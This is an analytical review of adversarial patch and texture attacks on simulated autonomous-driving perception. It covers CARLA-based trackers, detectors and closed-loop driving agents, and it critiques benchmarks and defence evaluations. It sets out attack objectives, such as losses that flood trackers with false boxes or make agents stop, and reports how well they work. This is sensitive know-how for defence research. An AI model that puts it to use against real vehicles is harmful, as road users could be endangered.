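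*Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) compares this kind of compositing with two alternatives. The researchers, from Intel and the research organisation MITRE, worked under GARD. When they pasted a patch directly onto a CARLA image, no shadow fell on it, although the pavement around it was shaded. Compositing the patch with corrected colours made it blend in better but left visible artefacts. They preferred to render the patch in CARLA by applying the pattern as a texture to the green rectangle.

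### Repeatable scenes

Liu and colleagues' data tool generates video from a configuration file and a random seed. In one example, two pedestrians on a street walk towards each other at 1.4 and 2 metres per second, and the tool records them for 300 frames at 30 frames per second. Editing the weather settings repeats the same walk in rain or fog. The tool also labels each object in every frame with a box, a class and an outline. Researchers can share the short file so that others can recreate the video.

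Repeatable scenes let researchers test a defence's assumptions separately. Liu and colleagues tried a defence that removes the static background of a video, including any patch on a wall. It worked with a fixed camera, but when they repeated the scene with slight camera movement, it no longer removed the patch. Such a defence could suit a security camera, but a car's camera moves for most of a journey.

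Image resolution mattered too. Another defence, trained on low-resolution images, looked for unusual colours, fine texture and strong saturation. It found the patch in a low-resolution street scene. In a high-resolution scene, one of its masks marked the wrong place and another included many false positives. Liu and colleagues show example images for both findings but give no scores, so it is unclear how often these failures happen.

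The resolution problem could affect Armory's own tests. Armory's *Adversarial Datasets* lists the 20 development videos for single-object tracking at 1280 by 960 pixels and the 20 test videos, as of version 0.15.0, at 800 by 600. If a defence searches in squares of 20 pixels, as ADAV does, each square would span 1.6% of the picture's width during development and 2.5% in the test. The change in resolution could account for part of any difference between the two sets of scores.

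### Following one pedestrian

The baseline defence for single-object tracking is ordinary video compression, which may remove some of the patch's fine detail. Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* gives the tracker's mean IoU with the pedestrian's true box:

| Videos | Clean, no defence | Clean, compressed | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 development | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
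| 20 test | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On the test videos, the patch removed 0.37 of the undefended tracker's 0.52. Compression recovered 0.02 under attack and cost 0.07 without one. If a share $p$ of videos contained a patch, compression would raise the average score only if

$$0.02\,p>0.07\,(1-p)$$

which requires $p$ to exceed 78%. On the development videos, compression improved both scores, so a researcher who had seen only those would probably have recommended it.

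Compression looks better when judged only by the share of the clean score that remains under attack, which on the test videos is 38% with compression and 29% without. More than half of this apparent advantage arises because compression lowers the clean score.

Armory also gives a success rate, averaged over several overlap thresholds. By the usual definition, success at threshold $\theta$ is the share of frames in which the IoU exceeds $\theta$. Averaged evenly over all thresholds, it equals the mean IoU:

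$$\int_0^1 P(\mathrm{IoU}>\theta)\,d\theta=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IoU}]$$

This probably explains why the two published scores never differ by more than 0.03. The success rate adds almost no information, and neither score shows when the tracker lost the pedestrian. The timing matters for GoTurn because it searches near its previous box and may not recover from one early error. A score of 0.15 under attack could mean poor overlap throughout the video, or normal overlap for the first 29% and none afterwards.

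The baseline attack may be stronger than a real poster, because someone who puts up a poster cannot tailor it to the exact movements of a future passer-by. Armory loads one video at a time, so the attack apparently optimises a separate patch for each video and is then scored on the same frames. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a child walking past a wall. A patch optimised on one video overfitted to that video, while one optimised on ten worked on different people approaching from any direction.

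### Following several pedestrians

Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* compares two attacks on 20 development videos, with JPEG compression of each frame as the defence. "Adversarial Patch" computes gradients through the insertion step, as described above, while "Robust DPatch" uses an insertion step that does not pass gradients back. The last column of the table gives the geometric mean of DetA and AssA, to check the published HOTA.

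| Defence and attack | DetA | AssA | HOTA | $\sqrt{\mathrm{DetA}\cdot\mathrm{AssA}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, clean | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| None, Adversarial Patch | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| None, Robust DPatch | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| JPEG, clean | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| JPEG, Robust DPatch | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

The HOTA scores match the geometric mean of DetA and AssA to within 0.01. A small shortfall like the one in the bottom row is expected, because HOTA averages the geometric means at many overlap thresholds, and this average can't exceed the geometric mean of the averaged DetA and AssA.

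Adversarial Patch did far more damage than Robust DPatch. It took at most 100 steps of size 0.02, while Robust DPatch took up to 1,000 steps of size 0.002. The maximum number of steps multiplied by the step size is the same for both, so usable gradients are a likely reason for the difference. Robust DPatch was also considerably slower.

Both attacks harmed detection much more than identity tracking. Adversarial Patch cut DetA by 63% and AssA by only 8%. On a logarithmic scale, which turns the product inside HOTA into a sum, the loss of detection accuracy accounts for 92% of the fall in HOTA under Adversarial Patch and 82% under Robust DPatch.

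The small fall in AssA also suggests that the patch mainly caused two kinds of detection error: false boxes with identities of their own, and pedestrians whom the tracker missed from beginning to end. Both lower DetA without affecting AssA. If the patch had hidden every pedestrian in half of the frames, AssA would have dropped sharply too, because it falls when the tracker finds only part of a track.

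Results on still images make false boxes the more likely explanation. An earlier edition of Armory's *Scenarios* gives error counts for a version of Robust DPatch against Faster R-CNN on CARLA images. With medium-sized patches, false objects rose from 1.2 to 12.4 per image, while the share of real objects that went undetected stayed at 0.39. Small and large patches produced the same pattern, though each test had only ten images. If Adversarial Patch only added false boxes to the videos and hid nobody, it would need to add at least 1.7 per real pedestrian to lower DetA from 0.49 to 0.18. A car with such a detector might brake for people who are not there, and HOTA doesn't distinguish that danger from the danger of missing a real person.

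JPEG compression made tracking worse with or without a patch. It lowered the clean HOTA by 0.13, to 0.42, while Robust DPatch lowered the undefended tracker's HOTA by only 0.07, to 0.48. Compression also didn't reduce the attack's effect, which was still a drop of 0.08 for the defended tracker. Compression discards fine detail that the detector probably needs to recognise small or distant pedestrians.

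There is no result for Armory's JPEG defence against Adversarial Patch. According to Armory, the defence doesn't run in PyTorch, the framework that computes the gradients, so the attack cannot be optimised through it. The defence's only score under attack therefore comes from the weaker attack.

### Perturbing the whole camera image

Flooding a tracker with false boxes is the explicit aim of the attack that Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, tested on CARLA video. Instead of placing a patch in the scene, they added a faint disturbance to every pixel of the camera image. They set its maximum strength to 8, presumably out of 255 brightness levels. The attack increases the loss

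$$L_{adv}=\frac{\sum_i \sigma(c_i)\,\sigma(p_i)}{\sum_i\big[\sigma(w_i)\,\sigma(h_i)\big]^2}$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence of candidate box $i$, $p_i$ its class probability, and $w_i$ and $h_i$ its width and height. The function $\sigma$ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1. The loss grows when the detector becomes more confident in its candidates and when the boxes shrink, so the attack favours many small, confident detections.

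Wu and colleagues paired the detectors YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 with the trackers SORT, Deep SORT, Strong SORT and OC-SORT. These trackers predict each object's next position from its recent motion and match the predictions to new detections. To find out whether these conventional trackers could compensate for the detector's errors, the researchers attacked 300 consecutive frames on each of seven CARLA maps.

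Under attack, HOTA with YOLOv3 fell from 53.5–56.2%, depending on the tracker, to 14.9–17.0%. With YOLOv4, it fell to 25.1–26.9%. The scores under attack differed by about ten points between detectors but only about two between trackers. Wu and colleagues attribute YOLOv4's better result to its producing fewer, larger false boxes.

They also report multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), an older score that subtracts all errors from 1:

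$$\mathrm{MOTA}=1-\frac{\mathrm{FN}+\mathrm{FP}+\mathrm{IDSW}}{\mathrm{GT}}$$

Here FN is the number of missed objects, FP the number of false boxes, IDSW the number of identity switches, and GT the number of true objects in all frames. The worst result was −772.6%, which means an average of 8.7 errors per true object. At most one of these can be a miss, so at least 7.7 were false boxes or identity switches.

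The scores may understate how much damage the attack can do. Wu and colleagues took one step per frame to improve the disturbance and carried the result into the next frame, so the first frames contained few false boxes and the tracker was largely unaffected. An attacker with time for more steps per frame could do damage sooner.

Wu and colleagues' attacker alters the digital image and changes the disturbance with every frame, while Armory's attacker places one fixed pattern in the street. Wu and colleagues also trained a single disturbance on one map and applied it to all frames. Like the patch that Pavlitskaya and colleagues pasted, it was fixed in the image rather than in the street.

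This fixed disturbance was generally less effective. YOLOv3 classified most of the resulting false objects as birds, and YOLOv4 classified most of them as chairs. A system that tracks only vehicles would often discard these detections.

Wu and colleagues did not test any defences, and their results provide little evidence about defences that find and mask a patch, because the disturbance has no boundary to detect.

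### What 20 videos can support

Exact labels remove errors of annotation but don't make a small sample larger. Suppose the change that a defence makes to the mean IoU varies between videos with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 20 videos, the 95% margin of error on the average change is

$$2.09\times\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{20}}\approx 0.07$$

The standard deviation is an assumption because the Armory baselines include only averages. If it is right, 20 videos are more than enough to show that a patch that lowers the score by 0.37 does harm, but too few to show that compression helps when it raises the attacked score by 0.02. Reducing the margin of error to 0.02 would take more than 200 videos.

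Counting the videos that a defence improves requires no such assumption. A defence with no effect would improve about half of them by chance. A defence has to improve at least 15 of 20 videos for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If a defended tracker never lost the pedestrian in 20 independent videos, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

A simulator can produce far more material. MOTChallenge's *MOTSynth MOT* describes 764 pedestrian-tracking videos made with the game Grand Theft Auto V, each 90 seconds long. They contain no adversarial patches, and optimising a patch for each video would take much longer than rendering the video. Additional videos are less useful if they reuse the same streets and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues' 2,100 frames, for instance, come from only seven maps.

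Scores also vary with the version of the software. The earlier edition of Armory's scenario page gives the undefended single-object tracker a clean score of 0.59 and an attacked score of 0.18 on 20 test videos, compared with 0.52 and 0.15 in the later baseline. The difference between the clean scores is as large as the change compression made to the later one, so a researcher who compares a new defence with a published baseline needs to rerun both in the same version. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed* lists further updates to the CARLA attack and new test results for multi-object tracking, so the development scores above are not the programme's final ones.

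The original software, now called GARD-Armory, is only for participants in the DARPA programme. Its developers direct everyone else to a successor, armory-library, which they reworked so researchers can import it into their own programs.

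## Patches rendered inside the simulator and seen by a moving camera

Armory adds the patch after CARLA has drawn each frame. In *ALLUDE*, Phute and colleagues object to this kind of compositing because small errors in the placeholder's corners make the pattern change from frame to frame, and because the pattern does not respond to the light and physics of the scene.

Suppose a billboard is 40 pixels wide in the picture. If software places its left corners two pixels too far left in one frame and two pixels too far right in the next, the patch shrinks from 42 pixels to 38, about a tenth, in a thirtieth of a second. A real billboard 40 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h grows by only 1.2% in that time. The same error matters much less when the billboard is 400 pixels wide, so the fault is worst at long range.

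Phute and colleagues argue that this inconsistency makes attacks look stronger and defences weaker than they are, but they do not measure the effect. *ALLUDE* neither compares a composited pattern with the same pattern rendered in the same scenes nor tests a defence. The direction of the error isn't obvious either, because an attacker who optimises through the faulty corners can exploit them, but random jitter could spoil a carefully fitted pattern.

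The objection about lighting has better evidence behind it, although that evidence comes from single photographs. When Hingun and colleagues added patches to photographs of real traffic signs, matching the light and perspective, existing attacks failed on most images, whereas attacks on simpler benchmarks often succeed almost every time. Success on simplified versions of their test was only weakly correlated with success on the realistic one. The patch's lighting and position had the largest effects, and perspective had a somewhat smaller one. This supports the concern about unlit patches, but Armory's compositing already includes some colour correction, so its error may be smaller.

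### Why a game engine gives no gradients

The obvious remedy is to let the simulator draw the patch. An attacker who wants to optimise the patch there needs to know how a change in the texture $T$ would change the detector's loss $L$ through the image $I$:

$$\nabla_T L=\left(\frac{\partial I}{\partial T}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_I L$$

The detector supplies $\nabla_I L$, the effect of each image pixel on the loss. Unreal Engine does not supply the other factor, the effect of each texture point on each image pixel, because game engines are built to render images quickly and do not record derivatives.

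Differentiable renderers such as Mitsuba and PyTorch3D do compute these derivatives, but they often lack simulation features, according to *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks that use such renderers. Researchers therefore tend to optimise a texture in a differentiable renderer and then test it in an engine such as Unreal or CARLA, which has those features but doesn't provide gradients.

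Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, found a way to use both kinds of renderer in each step. CARLA draws the patch, and the detector processes CARLA's image. To work out how to adjust the patch, the attack then substitutes the derivative of a simple perspective transformation for the one that CARLA cannot provide. If $c(\delta)$ is CARLA's image of patch $\delta$ and $r(\delta)$ the simple version, the combined image is

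$$g(\delta)=r(\delta)+\mathrm{sg}\big[c(\delta)-r(\delta)\big]$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients. The two copies of $r$ cancel in the image itself, leaving exactly what CARLA drew, but only the first $r$ contributes to the gradient.

For example, a point on the patch may have brightness 0.60 in the simple renderer but 0.24 in CARLA, which draws it in shade. The combined image contains 0.60 + (0.24 − 0.60) = 0.24, so the detector processes the shaded value. If the shade always removes 60% of the light, raising the point's brightness by 0.10 raises the image's by only 0.04, but the substitute gradient gives 0.10. This error in size has little effect on attack algorithms that use only the gradient's sign, which is still correct. The approximation requires both renderers to put the patch in the same place. Where a tree hides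 part of the patch, the simple renderer may supply a gradient for pixels that the patch cannot affect.

A flat perspective transformation cannot handle a texture wrapped around a car. *UNDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of *ALLUDE*, instead builds a matching Mitsuba scene for every frame of an Unreal sequence, with the camera and the attacked object in the same positions. Unreal renders the frames and the detector computes the loss. Mitsuba then converts the pixel gradients into changes to the texture, and the updated texture goes back into Unreal for the next round. *UNDREAM* also claims that composited attacks fail when placed in the simulation, but illustrates this with a picture rather than a score.

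### The same scenes with rendered patches

Xu and colleagues provide some of the missing numbers. They rebuilt 20 street scenes from a GARD object-detection test because the released images lacked the information needed to render anything new in them. Each scene contains a green rectangle that the attacker may cover with a patch. The attacks target a Faster R-CNN that detects vehicles and pedestrians. GARD had scored composited patches, whereas Xu and colleagues rendered every patch in CARLA before scoring it, including those they had optimised without CARLA's renderer.

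The table gives average precision at 50% overlap (AP50) and the numbers of false and missed objects in all 20 images. "Limit" is the largest change the attacker could make to any colour value of an ordinary mural, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Pattern on the rectangle | AP50 | False objects | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain green | 44.74% | 10 | 302 |
| Ordinary mural | 43.29% | 15 | 306 |
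| Optimised without CARLA's renderer, no limit | 38.73% | 16 | 314 |
| Optimised with CARLA's renderer, no limit | 0.00% | 157 | 476 |
| Optimised with CARLA's renderer, limit 8 | 4.22% | 110 | 436 |
| Optimised with CARLA's renderer, limit 4 | 17.12% | 86 | 391 |
| Optimised with CARLA's renderer, limit 2 | 33.20% | 44 | 342 |

Both unlimited attacks used the same algorithm, step size and 500 rounds, so using CARLA in the optimisation probably explains the gap between 38.73% and 0.00%. The patch made without CARLA's renderer added almost no false objects when CARLA rendered it. Some of that small effect could even be ordinary clutter, since the test did not include a random pattern for comparison. Xu and colleagues do not report how the same patch scored in composited images, so we don't know how much its performance dropped in CARLA, though it presumably worked much better in the kind of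 image it was designed on.

The result partly supports the complaint about compositing, because a patch that works in a composited test may fail in realistic light. Such a test can therefore overstate the strength of the patch it uses. It does not necessarily overstate the threat, since an attacker who accounts for lighting when optimising a rendered patch can defeat the detector completely. A defence that has beaten only patches designed for composited images may have been tested against weak attacks.

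The limited attacks also pose a problem for defences. With a limit of 8, the altered mural still looks like the original to a person, and it has no bold texture for a smoothing filter such as LGS to find. Xu and colleagues note that many defences look for such unusual textures, but they did not test any of these defences.

However, these were still images, and the attack was apparently optimised separately for each scene, using only the camera position from which it was scored. Xu and colleagues leave it to future work to combine the attack with expectation over transformation, which would prepare the patch for other views.

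### A hundred attacks along five camera paths

Phute and colleagues tested the effect of camera movement. *ALLUDE* attacks the surface of an object to hide it, which is a different task from disturbing the whole scene with a billboard. The optimised texture usually covers the entire object, such as a car or a bus, but it covers only the face of a stop sign and only the clothes of a pedestrian.

The system has ten objects, each in its own scene, nine weather and lighting conditions, four attack algorithms, five camera paths and three detectors, giving 5,400 combinations. The researchers ran 100 of them, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a small sample evenly over the options for each factor. For each of these, they optimised a new texture and scored it along the same camera path in the same weather.

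In 14 cases the detector could not find the object even without an attack. Of the remaining 86 attacks, 40 succeeded, meaning the object's mAP@50 fell below 0.5. In 62 cases the score dropped by at least 0.10. Success depended most on the type of object. All eight attacks on traffic lights succeeded, but only one of ten on pedestrians and none of ten on fire hydrants did. Phute and colleagues suggest that detectors recognise people and hydrants largely by their outline, which a surface texture cannot alter.

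The camera path was the only other significant factor ($p=0.020$). The paper gives success rates for the five paths but not the underlying counts. If the even sampling put 20 attacks on each path, only one set of whole numbers fits both the rounded percentages and the total of 40 successes in 86:

| Camera path | Success rate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Static, elevated | 78% | 7 of 9 |
| Tight orbit, 5–10 m away | 65% | 13 of 20 |
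| Wide orbit, 20–30 m away | 45% | 9 of 20 |
| Static, frontal | 41% | 7 of 17 |
| Flyover, 6–30 m away | 20% | 4 of 20 |

The highest rate is thus based on nine attacks, with a 95% interval from about 40% to 97%, compared with about 6% to 44% for the flyover. Eleven of the 14 excluded cases must have been static elevated views. A fixed camera that misses the object in one frame will probably miss it in all of them, while a moving camera usually gets at least one good view, so its case is not excluded.

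Phute and colleagues conclude that attack success falls as the camera's path becomes more complex, but their figures don't follow such a simple pattern, because the tight orbit was easier to attack than the static frontal view. Distance seems to matter as well as movement, and the flyover changes both distance and angle. Both also change as a car approaches a billboard, although the angle varies less than in a flyover.

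Weather had no significant effect ($p=0.84$), but with only about ten attacks per condition, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The attacker also knew the weather in advance, which is an unusual advantage. It is unclear how much the attacker could use that knowledge, because the supplement to *ALLUDE* describes computing the detector's loss on images from Mitsuba, which does not support complex weather, according to the main paper.

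### Earlier sequences from a moving observer

Before *ALLUDE*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) also found that the observer's movement matters. Their paper, *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*, introduced the DCI dataset, which includes seven continuous scenes filmed from the viewpoint of a driver, a drone or a monitoring camera. Each scene appears at noon, at night and at a wet, cloudy sunset. They covered a car with textures from three published attacks, FCA, ASA and DAS, and ran three detectors on the images.

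CARLA draws only the street in these sequences. It passes the position and lighting settings to a separate neural renderer, which draws the car. Software then cuts out the car with a mask and lays it over the street. This gives the car a three-dimensional shape, but its lighting still has to match the street's, which a different program computed.

Even without an attack, detection was poor in the scenes with a moving observer. Average precision for the car was about 30% in a parking lot, compared with almost 100% in one of the stationary scenes. An attack can reduce a low score by less than a high one, so a small drop in such a scene is weak evidence that the detector resists the attack.

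In one scene the attacks appeared to help the detector. When the car turned left at noon, YOLOv3 scored 42.2% with the original paint, 58.7% with FCA, 55.8% with ASA and 69.6% with DAS, perhaps because the patterned car stood out better from the street. Such reversals are not visible in the average drops Zhang and colleagues report, which are 7.7 points for FCA, 14.5 for ASA and 7.3 for DAS. Their statement that weather made little difference also holds only on average, since YOLOv3's clean score at a traffic circle was 77.0% at noon and 39.0% at night.

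The DCI test did not include a random texture, so its drops combine the effect of the optimisation with that of any unfamiliar paint.

### A random texture also hides the car

The second experiment by Phute and colleagues is closer to a real attack because the pattern stays fixed, and it did include a random texture. They painted an Audi e-tron with three published textures (CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA), one of their own, and random noise, and tested each in 13 conditions without further optimisation. The detector was DETR, which uses a transformer network. The table gives the car's mAP@50 for the most informative textures; a lower score means the texture hid the car better. All weather tests used the static elevated camera, and all tests of other camera paths were run at noon in clear weather.

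| Condition | Normal paint | Random | RAUCA | ALLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dusk | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Night | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light rain | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium rain | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy rain | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
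| Heavy fog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Static frontal | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Flyover | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Tight orbit | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Wide orbit | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

RAUCA and the ALLUDE texture hid the car completely in all nine weather conditions, and Phute and colleagues call the effect "weather-invariant". But a texture of random noise also reduced the score to 0.10 or less in five of the nine (dusk, night, medium rain, heavy rain and heavy fog), so in those conditions the test can hardly distinguish an optimised attack from random noise. The evidence of an adversarial effect comes from clear noon and from light and medium fog, where the random texture had no effect, and to a lesser extent from light rain.

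Each weather result also comes from a stationary camera. Its 48 frames show almost the same view, so the score tends to jump between 0 and 1 and provides little more evidence than a single trial. The ALLUDE texture had a further advantage because its designers had optimised it from exactly this camera position.

RAUCA's published average of 0.46 over camera paths includes the static frontal view but not the static elevated one. On the three moving paths alone, its average is 0.54. The optimised ALLUDE texture averages 0.83 on those paths, and CAMOU and FCA average 0.81 each, so all three hid the car less well than random noise, which averages 0.76. Only RAUCA beat the random texture on every path, by about 0.1 on the flyover and tight orbit and by 0.46 on the wide orbit, even though it was originally optimised against a different detector, YOLOv3.

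*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a larger benchmark, had already shown how strongly random paint can affect detectors. The researchers imported the patterns from 23 published attacks into CARLA's engine and tested 48 detectors. For each of the main vehicle and person attacks, they rendered 7,200 images covering ten weather conditions, 16 viewing directions, five distances, and several objects and places. The views were identical for every attack, which is nearly impossible to arrange outdoors, but the images did not follow a continuous camera path.

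Random noise accounted for most of the damage in several cases. DETR's mAP@50 was 0.636 with normal paint, 0.114 with random noise and 0.048 with ACTIVE, one of the strongest attacks. Noise alone caused 89% of the loss seen with ACTIVE. For YOLOv8, the corresponding scores were 0.929, 0.791 and 0.761, and noise caused 82% of a much smaller loss. Faster R-CNN fell from 0.772 to 0.375 with noise and to 0.141 with ACTIVE, so optimisation made a larger difference for that detector.

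DETR had the lowest score under random noise of all 48 detectors, so the fixed-texture test in *ALLUDE* might have separated attack from noise more clearly with another detector.

Lian and colleagues measure attack success relative to normal paint, whereas most studies measure it relative to noise. Even so, most attacks on person detection had success rates below 20%, and some rates were negative because the pattern made people easier to detect. When the researchers removed bad weather, night scenes and long distances to approximate the conditions in an earlier paper, the attacks became noticeably stronger. A defence tested only at close range on a clear day would therefore face stronger attacks than in the full benchmark, but a car would meet those conditions for only part of its journey.

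### Printing, cameras and the engine's own picture

A rendered patch does not flicker from misplaced corners, so a defence that checks temporal consistency cannot succeed by detecting that artefact of the test. None of these studies of rendered textures tested any defence on its sequences. They also scored detections without using a tracker or considering the order of the frames, so even the results from the continuous camera paths in *ALLUDE* do not show how long a car went undetected.

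The engine draws whatever colours the texture file contains, but a printer may not be able to reproduce them. Penalising unprintable colours can reduce that problem. Hull and colleagues note that covering a large surface is also expensive, so some attackers restrict the pattern to a small area such as a car door. *ALLUDE* wraps a texture around a whole simulated Audi at no cost.

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of printing separately, on an image classifier. They altered every pixel of six photographs slightly, printed them on an office laser printer and photographed the sheets with a phone. The classifier recognised five of the six unaltered pictures. With a digital attack limited to 8, it recognised none on the computer, but it recognised three again after printing. When the researchers printed and photographed the pictures after every round of optimisation, the classifier recognised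 none of the final prints. This is the same method as in CARLA, with a real printer and camera replacing the engine. It took 113 printouts for six flat pictures under one set of conditions, and would be far more laborious for a billboard filmed from a moving car.

A simulated camera also leaves out many effects of a real one, including sensor noise, lens faults and automatic exposure, unless somebody adds them. The computer running the simulator can also change the saved images. Phute and colleagues found that Unreal automatically applies the standard brightness encoding for screens on Windows, but not on Linux servers without a display. A surface stored at 48% brightness on Windows would be stored at about 20% on such a server. They corrected the difference, but a researcher who overlooked it would be testing the patch and the detector on much darker images.

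It is harder to establish whether the engine's light and materials are realistic enough. Lian and colleagues show readers a set of convincing street images and ask which are simulated, then reveal that Unreal generated all of them. This is evidence about human viewers, but a detector may respond to texture details that people ignore. Hingun and colleagues checked their patches on photographs more directly. They photographed 11 traffic signs in each of four scenes, with and without a printed patch, giving 44 pairs of pictures. They then inserted the same patch digitally into the clean photograph of each pair and measured how much the result differed from the photograph of the printed patch. Their best method still misplaced the corners by about 1.1 units, presumably pixels, and missed the true colour values by about 0.11, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. The equivalent check for a simulator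 would be to film a printed patch with a camera moving along a measured path, rebuild the street in the engine and compare the detector's errors frame by frame.

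## Closed-loop tests in which the attacked system drives

In *ALLUDE* and similar tests, the camera follows the same path whatever the detector reports. In a closed-loop test, the driving system's own output moves the camera. If $s_t$ is the state of the car and the street at step $t$, $o_t$ the camera frame and $u_t$ the steering, throttle and brake commands, then

$$o_t=C(s_t,\delta),\qquad u_t=A(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=F(s_t,u_t)$$

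Here $C$ is the camera's view of a scene containing patch $\delta$, $A$ is the whole driving system, and $F$ covers the car's physics and the surrounding traffic. A perception error changes $u_t$ and so the car's speed and position, which in turn change the patch's apparent size and angle in the next camera image. Swerving may take the patch out of view and let the car recover, while braking will keep it in view for longer.

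Closed-loop tests are also harder to score. Once an attacked car has braked, its camera records later frames from different places than in the clean run, so researchers can no longer compare the two runs frame by frame. Closed-loop studies therefore measure outcomes such as collisions, unwanted stops and the share of the route completed.

### The same failure at three distances

Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. A pedestrian steps into its lane, and a patch hides her from the detector for the first 20 frames, or 0.67 seconds. With speed $v$, failure time $\tau$ and braking rate $b$, the car stops in time only if her distance $D$ satisfies

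$$D\;\ge\; v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b}\;\approx\;9.3+13.8\;\approx\;23\text{ metres}$$

The calculation ignores the computer's own delay.

| Distance when she steps out | No failure | Failure of 0.67 s |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | stops 26 m short | stops 17 m short |
| 20 m | stops 6 m short | hits her at 23 km/h |
| 10 m | hits her at 26 km/h | hits her at 49 km/h |

The detector misses the same 20 frames in every row, so an open-loop test would give all three cases the same score. The failure turns a safe stop into a collision only when the starting distance is between about 14 and 23 metres. A closed-loop test that always starts from one distance could therefore make the patch look harmless or deadly, depending on the distance chosen. At 10 metres, the car crashes with or without the patch, so a count of collisions would show no difference, although the patch nearly doubles the impact speed.

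### Live simulation is not always a closed loop

In *AVATAR*, Sharma, Narayan and colleagues (2024) sort patch tests into three levels. Researchers apply patches to sets of still images at level 1, analyse recorded frames of an attacked scene at level 2, and run the detector live inside a simulation at level 3. Sharma and colleagues argue that most research stays at level 1. They built a CARLA-based tool for level 3, in which a user can put a patch on a vehicle or billboard and choose the weather, traffic and detector.

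They recorded the YOLO detector's confidence in its vehicle detections throughout 100 simulated drives, 40 without a patch and 60 with one. Confidence stayed above 85% in the drives without a patch. It fell and fluctuated when a patch was present, most at noon in clear weather, and less in rain, in dust storms and at night. After each drive, a classifier used the spread of these values to decide whether a patch had been present.

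Level 3 doesn't guarantee a closed loop. A detector can run live while the simulator's autopilot drives using the true positions of other road users. The detector's confidence then varies with the scene but doesn't affect it. A patch can cause a crash in simulation only if the attacked model controls the car.

### Attacking complete driving agents

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked models that control the car. They tested three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for complete driving software, without changing the developers' code or weights. TCP and NEAT predict waypoints, which are positions the car should pass through next. A PID controller turns these into steering and throttle commands, using the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Rails predicts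 the commands directly. All three use cameras without LiDAR.

The attacker knows the weights of the vision model but nothing about the rest of the agent. The researchers drove each agent through the chosen location five or eight times, saved its camera images, and optimised a patch on them. To stop a car whose model outputs a braking value $b_t$ between 0 and 1, they minimised $1-b_t$. For a model that outputs waypoints $(x_i,y_i)$, with the car at the origin, they minimised

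$$\sum_i \left(x_i^2+y_i^2\right)$$

which is smallest when the planned path goes nowhere. They then rendered the patch on the road in CARLA and let the agent drive.

All three agents stopped and failed to complete the route. For TCP, the researchers also tried no patch, a patch of random noise, and a patch optimised without allowing for changes in colour and resolution. The car kept driving in each case, and three repetitions gave the same result. This is good evidence that the optimised pattern caused the stop.

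Closed-loop testing probably helped the attack, because a car that stops in front of a patch keeps receiving almost the same image, so the error that stopped it can continue indefinitely. In recorded footage, the camera would have passed the patch within a few seconds.

Steering was much harder to attack. The researchers tried to push TCP into the opposing lane on a straight road and to make TCP and NEAT miss a right turn. The patches changed the direction of the predicted waypoints, but the cars stayed on course. Both agents compare the waypoints with the next GPS target on the route and, if the two directions differ too much, steer towards the target instead.

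Wong and colleagues switched this rule off to find out how much it mattered. TCP then left its lane under attack. NEAT still made the turn, and they suggest that its PID controller absorbed the error. But when they kept the rule off and replaced the model's prediction with a constant wrong angle, the controller passed the error on and the car left its lane. The controller evidently doesn't absorb every error, so the patch's effect on NEAT may have been too weak or too brief.

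| Attack | TCP | NEAT | Rails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping patch | car stops | car stops | car stops |
| Steering patch | GPS rule overrides it | car stays on course | not reported |
| Steering patch, GPS rule off | car leaves lane | car stays on course | not reported |
| Constant wrong angle, GPS rule off | car leaves lane | car leaves lane | not reported |

Rails would have been the most useful comparison for steering, because it doesn't use GPS targets and has no such rule to overcome.

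The GPS rule protects the car's route but not its speed, so it did nothing against the stopping patch. Wong and colleagues calculate that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town, but the calculation does not show what would happen in the rest. They also note earlier evidence that GPS rules can cause driving errors when there is no attack.

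The stopping result depends on favourable rendering of the patch. CARLA's daylight bleached the colours so much that the researchers disabled lighting effects on the patch, so it showed its own colours like a screen. A printed sheet on the road would have to work in sun and shade. The case study also covers only two locations in one town, and the attacker had rehearsed at both with the same agent.

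### Driving scores when the camera signal is corrupted

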